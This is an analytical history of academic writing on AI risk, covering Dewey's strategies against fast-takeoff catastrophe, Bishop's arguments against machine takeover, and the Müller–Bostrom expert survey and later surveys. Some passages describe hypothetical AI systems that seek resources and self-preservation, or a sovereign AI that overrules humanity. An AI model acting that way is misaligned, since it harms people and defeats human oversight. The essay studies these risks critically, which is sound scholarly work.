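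Kornai still relied on Gewirth a decade later, in his April 2025 slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (Kornai, 2025). He distinguished "players", which admit that they can set their own goals, from other systems, and thought it would not be hard to turn language models into players. He wrote that players are easy to detect because they have to declare themselves, and that by doing so they submit to Gewirth's principle. But a language model can produce the declaration whether or not it has goals, and even a sincere declaration may create an obligation without giving the machine a motive to fulfil it, much as people can sign a contract and still break it.

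### The moral status of a copied brain

Under Gewirth's argument, people must also respect the freedom and well-being of any machine that has purposes of its own. In the last paper of the issue, on the ethics of whole brain emulation, Sandberg considered the related questions of whether an emulation, such as a software copy of a laboratory animal's brain, could suffer and whether it would have rights.

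Laboratories might welcome emulated mice as a replacement for live ones in some experiments. An emulation is most useful if it responds as a real mouse would, including to injury, but the more closely it does so, the harder it is to be confident that it feels nothing. A laboratory can also run as many copies as it likes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an emulated mouse suffers and a laboratory runs 10,000 copies, the expected number of suffering mice is 100. A philosopher who is sure that software cannot feel will put the chance at zero, but not everyone finds Searle's arguments that conclusive.

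Machines other than emulations may also need ethical treatment. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller doubted whether anything can have goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. If it cannot, people have to treat a machine with goals ethically, and they need a moral justification for sealing it in a box or rewriting its values. He also noted that plans to control a superintelligence or make it friendly assume it will be an agent with goals, though it might have no goals and no individuality.

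### From journal issue to book

The journal issue drew so many readers that its publisher suggested turning it into a book with some recent material. By then Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others had warned about AI in a newspaper. Established AI researchers were uneasy about the publicity. Müller quoted a statement by the current and past presidents of the field's main association, who thought doomsday scenarios were more science fiction than fact but still urged their colleagues to study the risks.

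CRC Press published the book in 2016. It contains the nine papers from the issue, a revised editorial by Müller, and new chapters by Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, and J. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, assumed that AI projects will one day each carry some risk of a sudden rise to superintelligence that ends in catastrophe. Dewey argued that humanity's chances of survival will then fall exponentially until someone ends the period of risk. If each project has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival halves about every 34 projects. Safer methods that cut the risk to 1 per cent would slow the halving to about every 69 projects, but the chance of survival would still fall towards zero.

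The conclusion depends on the risk per project staying above some minimum. If the first project carries a 10 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of survival levels off at about 81 per cent, however many projects follow. Someone who expects engineers to learn quickly from their mistakes may therefore see no need for a special plan to end the danger. But Dewey thought a strategy also has to deal with the possibility that many projects will be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution to the control problem, since a single well-run project does not lower the risk from careless ones.

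He thought that four kinds of strategy could plausibly end the period of risk:

- International coordination, in which governments agree to restrict or supervise dangerous projects.
- A sovereign AI, which acts on its own authority to prevent a catastrophe.
- An AI-empowered project, whose members keep control of a powerful AI and use it to stop dangerous work elsewhere.
- Some other decisive technological advantage, which would give its owner similar power without such an AI.

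He also wanted any strategy to work even if governments nationalised, regulated or restricted AI projects. International coordination faces the same problem Yampolskiy had raised about a worldwide ban, which is that no world government exists to enforce it. The other three strategies would give someone or something enough power to overrule everyone else. A sovereign AI with bad goals would itself be the catastrophe it was built to prevent, and a project with that much power might keep it after the danger had passed.

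### Bishop on why machines will not take over

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop replied to a television interview in which Hawking said that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede humans. Bishop agreed that AI was dangerous but thought the danger had a different source. He argued that no computer will ever match the whole human mind because it will lack consciousness, understanding and insight.

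Bishop's argument about consciousness is a reductio that he calls "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a program controls a robot for one minute and passes through a million internal states. A rock also passes through a long series of physical states in that minute, so one can pair each state of the program with a state of the rock. Under this pairing, the rock carries out the same computation as the robot. If the computation made the robot conscious, the rock would be conscious too, and so would a cup of tea. He finds that absurd and concludes that running a program never produces consciousness.

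One objection is that the pairing covers only what actually happened. If the robot had met a wall, the program would have gone into different states and turned the robot around, and nothing in the rock corresponds to this. Bishop lists Chalmers among the argument's critics. A defender can reply that it would be strange if the robot's feelings depended on how its program would have responded to a wall that wasn't there.

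To argue that computers lack understanding, Bishop applied Searle's Chinese room argument to a Google network that had learned to recognise cats from 10 million unlabelled images. Other researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make such a network misclassify it. Bishop took this as further evidence that the network does not understand what it sees. The finding is better evidence that the network is unreliable, which is worrying in an armed machine.

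When discussing insight, he turned to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had developed Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem and concluded that no program can reproduce mathematical insight. A common reply is that people can see that a system's unprovable sentences are true only if they know the system is consistent, and it may be impossible to know that about a system as complicated as a human mind.

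Bishop inferred a permanent "humanity gap" from these arguments. He claimed that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone, so machines will never make people redundant. He added that a robot without understanding cannot form its own goals, so it would have no reason to subjugate humanity unless its engineers had programmed it to.

Even if all three arguments are sound, machines could still be dangerous, because dangerous competence may not need consciousness. Omohundro's chess robot gets its final goal from its designers and works out that computers and money would help. It does not need to feel anything about chess. Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, described a path to catastrophe in which someone accidentally misuses very powerful inference and planning. The system pursues resources and self-preservation as means, and causes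 damage as a side effect. Consciousness plays no part in this path, and Bostrom dealt with it in a footnote.

Bishop could answer that planning at this level requires understanding. But Searle had already allowed that a program might behave perfectly without understanding in his sense. If Bishop instead means an ability that shows in behaviour, he needs evidence that programs cannot acquire it, and his arguments about rocks and Chinese characters provide none. The argument from insight is more relevant, since a machine that could never invent anything new would be bad at designing better machines. But Penrose's reasoning shows at most that a program cannot establish certain mathematical truths, which it would not need in order to break into a bank.

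The humanity gap is not much protection either, because even if a person with an AI always beats the AI alone, most people would not be part of such a team.

Bishop was more persuasive about military AI. A member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he doubted that machines could meet three duties under the laws of war: telling combatants from civilians, responding proportionately, and judging when force is necessary. He quoted an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably recognise the mother's fear and hold his fire, but an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

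Bishop also feared that machines would escalate a conflict while no human was watching. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a scholarly book about flies was priced at $23,698,655.93. South Korea had installed armed robots on its border with the North, though people in a nearby command centre controlled them. Bishop imagined a scenario in which both Koreas had robots that acted without waiting for human commands, and a minor incursion grew into a nuclear confrontation.

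Bishop called this danger "Artificial Stupidity" and thought it was a real existential threat that already existed. He ended his chapter by advising people to be very concerned, although the publisher's description of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* had him explaining why there is no need to worry. His pricing programs are a small counterexample to his own argument about goals, since they reached a price of $23 million without understanding anything or being told to set that price.

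## The 2013 Oxford conference and the survey of expert opinion

Müller held the second PT-AI conference at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 21 and 22 September 2013, nine months after AGI-Impacts. He was by then a research fellow at FHI, but he kept the subject as broad as it had been in Thessaloniki. The conference listed 21 themes, including "super-intelligence", consciousness, perception and robot ethics.

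PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists eight keynotes. Russell opened the conference with a talk on rationality, and Dennett closed it by asking whether brains are computers and, if so, what kind. In between, Shanahan spoke on consciousness and the frame problem, Bringsjord on IBM's Watson, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi on how the world is becoming friendlier to AI. Michael Wheeler discussed extended cognition, the idea that some thinking happens outside the brain, in things like notebooks. The other two speakers were Jean-Christophe Baillie, a roboticist, and Theodore Berger, who was working on an implant to restore memory.

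Four of the eight keynote speakers had already written about the singularity or Friendly AI. Dennett and Shanahan had replied to Chalmers, Bringsjord had called believers in the singularity fideists, and Russell had co-written the textbook that summarised Yudkowsky's ideas. But none of the keynote titles mentions either topic.

Another 34 talks ran two at a time, and the programme had no session on risk. In a session on "Morals" chaired by Sandberg, Müller presented a survey of experts that he had carried out with Bostrom. His talk came between Scheutz's, on why robots need moral competence, and Marcello Guarini's, on order effects in moral thinking. Brundage spoke last in the session, while Robin Zebrowski gave a talk called "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)" in the other room.

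### The Synthese Library volume

The papers came out in 2016 as *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume in Synthese Library, Springer's series on epistemology, logic and the philosophy of science. Müller (2016) reported that he had received 103 extended abstracts for the conference and accepted 34, after at least two referees had read each one without knowing who wrote it. Contributors, including those he had invited, then reviewed one another's full papers openly, which led to nine more rejections. The process took so long that the book reached the publisher more than a year and a half after the conference. Of the eight keynote speakers, only Russell, Bringsjord and Baillie have chapters in it.

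After the Thessaloniki conference, Müller had seen only a "move towards respectability" for talk of the singularity. In *New developments in the philosophy of AI*, his introduction to the new volume, Müller (2016) went further, writing that the long-term risks of AI "now appear to be a worthy concern". He was hardly a detached observer, since he had done as much as anyone to bring about this change. Only one of the book's 33 chapters, the survey, is mainly about superintelligence.

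Russell's chapter updates a paper he published in 1997. He takes the goal of AI as a field to be creating and understanding intelligence, and he asks what "intelligence" has to mean for researchers to make steady progress towards it. A common answer is perfect rationality of the kind Omohundro described, but no real machine can achieve this because the calculation takes time. For example, a chess program that examined every possible continuation to find the best move would run out of time before playing it.

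Russell prefers a standard called bounded optimality, which a machine meets if it runs the best program that its hardware allows. For a computer *M*, an environment *E* and a utility function *U*, this is the program *l* that gives the highest value of

*V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*)

where *V* is the utility that *M* can expect to obtain by running *l* in *E*. A chess program that meets the standard stops thinking when another second of search would cost more than it gains.

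The definition takes *U* as given, so even the pi machine could be boundedly optimal. Bounded optimality therefore fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis well, and choosing a good *U* is a separate problem.

Brundage's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016) is about the conduct of researchers. AI researchers often say that they should be socially responsible, but Brundage complained that most writing on AI's social effects covers one application at a time and gives little guidance to people working on others. He wanted the field to learn from "responsible innovation", an approach scholars had developed for nanotechnology, synthetic biology and geoengineering.

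He said that in such a practice, researchers should consider the social consequences of design decisions, reflect on why they chose one problem or application over another, and talk with the public about what people want from AI and need to know about it. For example, someone who works on medical images could build a program that replaces radiologists or one that points out what they have missed. The technical problems are similar, but the effects on hospitals may be very different.

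This approach complements Brundage's paper in the JETAI issue, where he had argued that well-behaved machines could still have bad social effects. It works best when a technology's effects appear gradually and researchers can respond to them. It offers less protection against the danger that worried Dewey, a sudden catastrophe caused by a single careless project.

### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

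The last chapter of the book is the survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explained that some people were worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction, and that they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed. They sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- PT-AI: the 88 participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference, whom they asked more than a year later. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy.
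- AGI: the 111 participants in the joint Oxford conferences of December 2012, whom they asked about ten days later. Most did technical work and wanted to build general AI.
- EETN: about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

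Müller and Bostrom sent a personal link and up to two reminders to everyone except the Greek researchers, for whom they had only a mailing list. Someone who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire, but their answers counted in both. The respondents in the four groups add up to the reported total of 170, so that total may count a few people twice.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term because "human-level" tends to provoke resistance and because existing terms, such as "singularity", would link the survey to a particular camp. In hindsight, they thought they should have explained "most". If there were 1,000 professions and 60 per cent of workers were in 50 of them, a machine that could do only those 50 could do most people's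 work but very few of the professions.

Respondents first chose the research approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, partly so that they would think about what it involved before giving dates. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48 per cent. Artificial neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 per cent and large datasets 36 per cent, although today's leading systems depend on all three. None of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46 per cent of the AGI group.

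Almost 18 per cent of respondents ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 4 per cent said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. Unless many of the others skipped the probability question, some respondents must have misread the options or ticked them carelessly.

### When machines might match people

For the main question, respondents assumed that science would continue without major negative disruption. They gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that HLMI would exist. The table shows the median year for each probability.

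| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

*Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, gives the PT-AI response rate as 43 per cent. The figure is probably the number of respondents, since 43 out of 88 is 49 per cent. The summary also repeats the combined dates in the row for the most cited authors.

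The averages were much later than the medians. For a 50 per cent probability, the average year was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers have a large effect on the average. If nine people say 2040 and one says 3000, the median is 2040 but the average is 2136.

Respondents could also answer "never", as seven did for the 50 per cent date and 28 for the 90 per cent date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. If they also left them out of the medians, as seems likely, the median of 2075 for the 90 per cent date is too early for the whole group. It would cover only the 142 or so respondents who gave a date. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of those 142 answers. The effect on the 50 per cent date is much smaller.

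HLMI did not arrive by the end of 2022, but this is only weak evidence against a forecast that put the chance at 10 per cent.

An earlier poll had given very different results. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, the organisers asked when machines would at the earliest be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41 per cent said never and another 41 per cent said in more than 50 years. "Every aspect" is a harder test than "most human professions", and the audiences differed, so nobody can tell from the two polls how far opinion had moved. Müller and Bostrom knew that forecasts had long tended to put AI about 25 years away, as Armstrong and colleagues had shown, and their survey's combined date was 27 or 28 years away.

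### Superintelligence and its effects

The last two questions asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Respondents first estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years. They then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Müller and Bostrom equated the worst of these, "extremely bad", with an existential catastrophe. The table gives medians for superintelligence and averages for the long-run effects, all in per cent.

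| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PT-AI | 10 | 60 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 15 | 90 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 5 | 55 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 10 | 75 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

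The low figures for two years weaken the use of expert opinion to support a very sudden intelligence explosion. The AGI group's answers did much to raise the figure for 30 years to 75 per cent. The typical respondent among the most cited authors put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at 50 per cent.

PT-AI's online results page gives the figures for the effects on humanity as 26, 30, 20, 15 and 19 per cent, which differ from those in the published chapter. The online figures add up to 110, although each respondent's answers were supposed to add up to 100. The chapter's figures do add up to 100, so they are the ones to use.

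Müller and Bostrom combined the two bad outcomes to get 31 per cent, which their abstract rounds to "about one in three". This is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, so it does not show how many experts expected a bad outcome. The average would be 31 per cent if everyone gave 31 per cent, or if 31 per cent of respondents were certain of a bad outcome and the rest were certain there would not be one.

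Journalists and bloggers often mistook the average probability of 18 per cent for the share of experts who expected a catastrophe. Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* (2015) quoted the Epoch Times, which had written that 18 per cent of the experts believed superintelligence would bring about an existential catastrophe. The security company Sophos made the same mistake in the title of a post, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). The average can be 18 per cent even when most experts think a catastrophe very unlikely, for example if 80 out of 100 say 5 per cent and the other 20 say 70 per cent.

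The chapter's heading and conclusion are also a little misleading. They present the 31 per cent as the chance that superintelligence turns out badly, but the question mentioned only HLMI. A respondent who worried that ordinary human-level machines would cause mass unemployment could have given "on balance bad" a high probability without thinking about superintelligence.

Some computer scientists had similar worries decades earlier. Müller and Bostrom cited a poll of 67 computer scientists, published in 1973 by the AI researcher Donald Michie. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

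### Who answered and who did not

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, noted that over 40 per cent of the responses came from the AGI conferences, whose participants gave the shortest timelines. Their own survey at three conferences in 2018 suggests that the choice of conference affects the forecasts. People at a conference on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI meeting, expected human-level AI sooner, and with less uncertainty, than people at two mainstream AI conferences.

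If each of Müller and Bostrom's four groups has equal weight, the average of the four median dates for a 50 per cent probability of high-level machine intelligence is 2047, seven years later than the combined median. The estimated probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome falls from 31 to about 28 per cent, and that of an existential catastrophe from 18 to 14 per cent.

People who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise gave two thirds of all the responses, and they still account for half the total when the groups are weighted equally. Among the 55 respondents in the other two groups, the average probability of an existential catastrophe was only about 7 per cent. Most of the AGI group had also just been to AGI-Impacts, where they could hear two days of talks on risk, about ten days before they received the questionnaire. They may have known more about the subject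 than the others or been more alarmed by the talks, and the survey cannot separate these two explanations. They also gave "extremely good" a higher probability than the most cited authors did, so the talks had not made them uniformly gloomy.

Relying only on the most cited authors avoids this problem but leaves a small sample. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began its account of expert opinion with "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", only 29 of whom had answered the survey.

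Across all four groups, 379 of the 549 people did not respond, and they may have differed from those who did. Dreyfus did not respond to the survey but told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. They quoted him in the chapter with his permission.

The invitation may have put off others who agreed with him. It said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave the full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy might not have wanted to supply data for the book, although another might have answered to correct it. The title also introduced the idea of danger just before respondents judged how dangerous AI is, which partly undermined Müller and Bostrom's effort to keep loaded words out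 of the definition. The letter did urge people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what non-respondents thought. They picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI much earlier than that group as a whole, with a 50 per cent probability by about 2025. The PT-AI participant gave a date a little earlier than the PT-AI group's average but decades later than its median. Müller and Bostrom said that three people were too few for confidence, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

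The check on non-respondents is even weaker than Müller and Bostrom admitted. It has no data on the 25 people who also ignored a personal request, and they are the ones most likely to resemble Dreyfus. Judged by the median, which is the figure people usually quote, one of the three replies supports the worry about response bias. The check also covered only the dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less afraid of AI, which is the more contentious question.

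Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions. They nevertheless thought the results were reason enough to study superintelligence before it was too late. They also made a more modest argument, that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligence would be good for humanity. That argument does not depend on any of the survey's 170 answers.

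### A rival survey

Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized him for it in *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (MIT Technology Review, 2016). Etzioni ran his own survey, asking Fellows of the AAAI, the field's main association, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never.

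These answers conflict with the earlier ones less than Etzioni thought. The most cited authors in the earlier survey had given HLMI a 50 per cent probability by 2050, and superintelligence only an even chance of following within 30 years. Most people with those views would also have told Etzioni "more than 25 years". The real difference is that a quarter of Etzioni's respondents said "never". He did not ask for probabilities, so we cannot tell how sure they were.

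Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They said Etzioni had missed that the book was influential because of its argument, not its survey data. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni's title doesn't follow from his data, because someone can expect superintelligence to be decades away and still consider it a threat, as Russell did.

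### Later surveys

Later researchers used larger and more conventional samples. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses. The blog Slate Star Codex welcomed the change from Bostrom's survey, which it accused of oversampling experts at "weird futurist conferences". Grace's respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent probability within 45 years, or by 2061. But they gave the automation of all jobs a 50 per cent probability within 120 years, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered the two questions logically equivalent.

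AI Impacts has since repeated that survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports on the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The forecast year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth round.

That is only two years later than Müller and Bostrom's combined date, but the new respondents were predicting something much harder. AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that matched a typical worker in most professions would meet the older definition but fall far short of this one. The new date was also only 18 years away when respondents gave it, so they were considerably more optimistic about the speed of progress than the similar dates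 suggest.

The methods differ too. Müller and Bostrom used the median answer for each probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts usually fits a probability curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. A two-year gap between results from the two methods means very little. Wording has a far larger effect. When AI Impacts asked in the same round about the automation of every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098, and its researchers could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

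Non-response remained a problem in a larger survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 per cent replied, the same rate as in the Greek group in 2013. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about an earlier round, quoted the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who complained that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She had received an invitation but ignored it, as she usually does with requests for work from strangers.

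Respondents in 2024 gave an average probability of 18.3 per cent that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is almost identical to the 18 per cent for "extremely bad" in the older survey, but the match is partly a coincidence because the questions and samples were different. The most cited authors, probably the closest of the four older groups to the new sample, averaged only 8 per cent.

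This time the published results also show the spread of opinion. The median was 10 per cent, well below the average, as one would expect if a minority gave very high numbers. Portfolio reports that, across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

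## Who published, how papers were chosen, and what became respectable

The survey of experts was the only paper on superintelligence in a book of more than thirty chapters, and PT-AI's earlier publications contained little more on the subject. The table covers the main collections from 2012 to 2016.

| Collection | Date | Editor | How papers were chosen | Papers | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
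| *Singularity Hypotheses* | 2012 | Eden and three others | Call and invitations; abstracts, then full essays | 19 | 7 |
| *Minds and Machines*, special issue | 2012 | Müller | Invited speakers from PT-AI 2011; referees | 5 | 1 |
| *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* | 2013 | Müller | Blind review of abstracts; second review of full papers | 30 | 3 |
| JETAI, special issue | 2014 | Müller | Blind review for the conference; editor's review of full papers | 9 | 6 |
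| *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* | 2016 | Müller | The nine JETAI papers and two new chapters | 11 | 8 |
| *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* | 2016 | Müller | Blind review of abstracts; open review among authors; some invited papers | 32 | 1 |

These figures exclude the editors' introductions and overviews. A paper counts as about catastrophic risk if its main subject is whether very capable machines could destroy or overpower humanity, or how people could prevent this. This includes sceptical papers on the subject, such as Bishop's.

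For the PT-AI books, the titles are almost enough to tell which papers qualify. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the contents of both books, under *1st PT-AI 2011* and *2nd PT-AI 2013*. Only Armstrong's chapter, Yampolskiy's two and the survey clearly qualify. Seven other papers are borderline: Sandberg's on copying brains, Gros's on emotions in advanced AI, David Anderson's on the moral status of machines, Dreyfus's on first steps, Russell's on rationality, Scheutz's on moral competence and Brundage's on responsible innovation. Including all seven would raise PT-AI's total from 5 papers to 12, still less than a fifth of the 67 it published.

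The JETAI issue was entirely about the risks and ethics of AI, but three of its papers do not fit the narrower rule. Armstrong and his co-authors wrote mainly about forecasting, Ted Goertzel made a forecast, and Sandberg asked what people owe to an emulated brain.

### What the referees saw

Double-blind review selected most of the papers Müller published, but reviewers at the blind stage usually saw only an abstract. The AGI-Impacts call for papers on PhilEvents specified abstracts of 400 to 800 words, slightly shorter than PT-AI's. Eden's book also began with abstracts, according to a call that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, and contributors then wrote essays of around 7,000 words. A referee can tell from an abstract whether an author has a clear thesis on a relevant subject, but usually not whether the argument works.

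The full papers often passed review more easily. In PT-AI's *Publication of Conference Papers*, Müller asked participants in the Thessaloniki conference to pick papers and review them, and told them that a few lines would normally be enough. He wanted to continue the conversations from the conference and to find out whether any papers were "not up to standards, after all". In the book, Müller wrote that the chapters had passed "two high hurdles". The second, the review of full papers, doesn't sound very demanding, which may help explain why Yampolskiy's remarks about consciousness and random number generators were published.

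Müller described no review of finished JETAI papers except his own, so perhaps no outside referee read the final version of some of them.

Selection for the 2016 Synthese volume was stricter at the second stage, when nine papers were rejected. Müller reported that he had accepted 34 submitted papers for the conference and that 27 submitted papers appeared in the book. If all 27 came from those 34, at most seven of the rejected papers were submissions, so at least two must have been by people he had invited.

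Whether a paper was invited or blind-reviewed can be a misleading guide to how closely it was read. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* was invited and faced little competition for its place, but it had three anonymous referees and may have been read more closely than many blind-reviewed papers. His paper with Armstrong and Sandberg on AIs that only answer questions also appeared in *Minds and Machines*, but in a regular issue rather than Müller's special issue. dblp lists 17 articles in the journal's Volume 22 (2012), not counting the introduction and book reviews. Two are about catastrophic risk, and Bostrom was an author of both.

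Nothing here suggests that papers on risk were easier to publish than others. Chapters on embodiment and computation went through the same process, so any doubt it raises about Yampolskiy's chapters applies to them too.

### The recurring authors

Between them, Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller and Yampolskiy wrote all five of PT-AI's papers on catastrophic risk. All but Yampolskiy worked at Oxford. The next table lists everyone who wrote for at least two of three groups of publications. It includes their chapters on other subjects but leaves out commentaries.

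| Author | Background | *Singularity Hypotheses* | PT-AI publications | JETAI issue or 2016 risk book |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Armstrong | FHI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sandberg | FHI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yampolskiy | University computer science | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Omohundro | AGI community | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben Goertzel | AGI community | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brundage | Technology policy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bringsjord | University philosophy and computer science | 1 | 2 | 0 |
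| Bishop | University computing | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Bostrom is missing only because both his papers were in PT-AI publications. MIRI is missing because none of its staff wrote for more than one of the three groups. Its staff wrote three of the seven chapters on danger in *Singularity Hypotheses*, and Sotala co-wrote a JETAI paper with two others, but none of them wrote for PT-AI.

Bishop and Bringsjord, the two critics in the table, were PT-AI regulars. Nine people have chapters in both PT-AI books, but Armstrong and Yampolskiy are not among them. The regulars mostly wrote about computation, information and the mind. People who wrote about risk did not become a fixed part of PT-AI, perhaps because they soon had their own conference.

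Few university philosophers defended the risk argument in these collections. Bostrom and Sandberg worked in Oxford's philosophy faculty, but at Bostrom's institute, FHI. Philosophers without ties to FHI, including Allen, Dreyfus and Proudfoot, appeared more often as critics or commentators.

### Editors, organisers and sponsors

Müller edited five of the six collections in the first table. dblp's *Conference on Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI)* also lists him as editor of the proceedings of the third conference, held in Leeds in 2017. By 2011 he had an Oxford fellowship alongside his post in Thessaloniki, and he gave FHI as his affiliation on the JETAI editorial.

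Bostrom had almost as many roles. He sat on the 2011 programme committee, gave an invited talk, published the resulting paper, helped to organise AGI-Impacts and wrote the survey with Müller. He was also connected to the Thessaloniki conference's funding. PT-AI thanked EUCog, a European research network, and Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology for their support. Müller coordinated EUCog, as he mentioned in his 2012 introduction. Bostrom directed the Oxford programme, according to a job advertisement that Sandberg (2012), in *Oxford*, forwarded to the extropians mailing list.

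This overlap makes the number of collections weaker evidence that the subject was serious. Suppose an editor is twice as likely to publish work on a serious subject as on a worthless one. If five editors independently decide to publish work on a subject, the odds that it is serious rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If one editor makes all five decisions for the same reasons, the odds only double. Müller's five collections fall between these cases because referees and staff at two publishers were also involved, but they are much closer to the single-editor case.

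The overlap is weaker evidence of favouritism. PT-AI lists all 30 members of the 2011 programme committee, and Bostrom was the only one from FHI. Allen and Bishop were also members. Eight of the ten non-keynote invited speakers sat on the committee, so Bostrom's double role was normal at that conference. Committee members wrote or co-wrote six of the 30 chapters in the proceedings, and none of those six was about catastrophic risk. The acceptance of Armstrong's and Yampolskiy's abstracts is therefore some of the better evidence that people outside Bostrom's circle thought the subject worth discussing.

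PT-AI 2011 also had academic sponsorship from four established bodies: the main American and European AI associations, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, and the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. Two of the four had not yet agreed when Müller sent out the call for papers. The journal *Minds and Machines* is connected to the computing and philosophy association through a society for the study of machines and mentality, which WordDisk's *Minds and Machines* describes as one of the association's special interest groups. Only a handful of the conference's 52 talks were about superhuman machines, so the sponsorship is weak evidence of what the four bodies thought of Bostrom's argument.

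AGI-Impacts was much closer to the people who were already worried. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller and Sandberg as the organisers. An organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens gave money, and the Singularity Institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety. A LessWrong post, *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December*, described the conference as highly relevant to readers and asked them to publicise it. These efforts may partly explain why most submissions were about risks.

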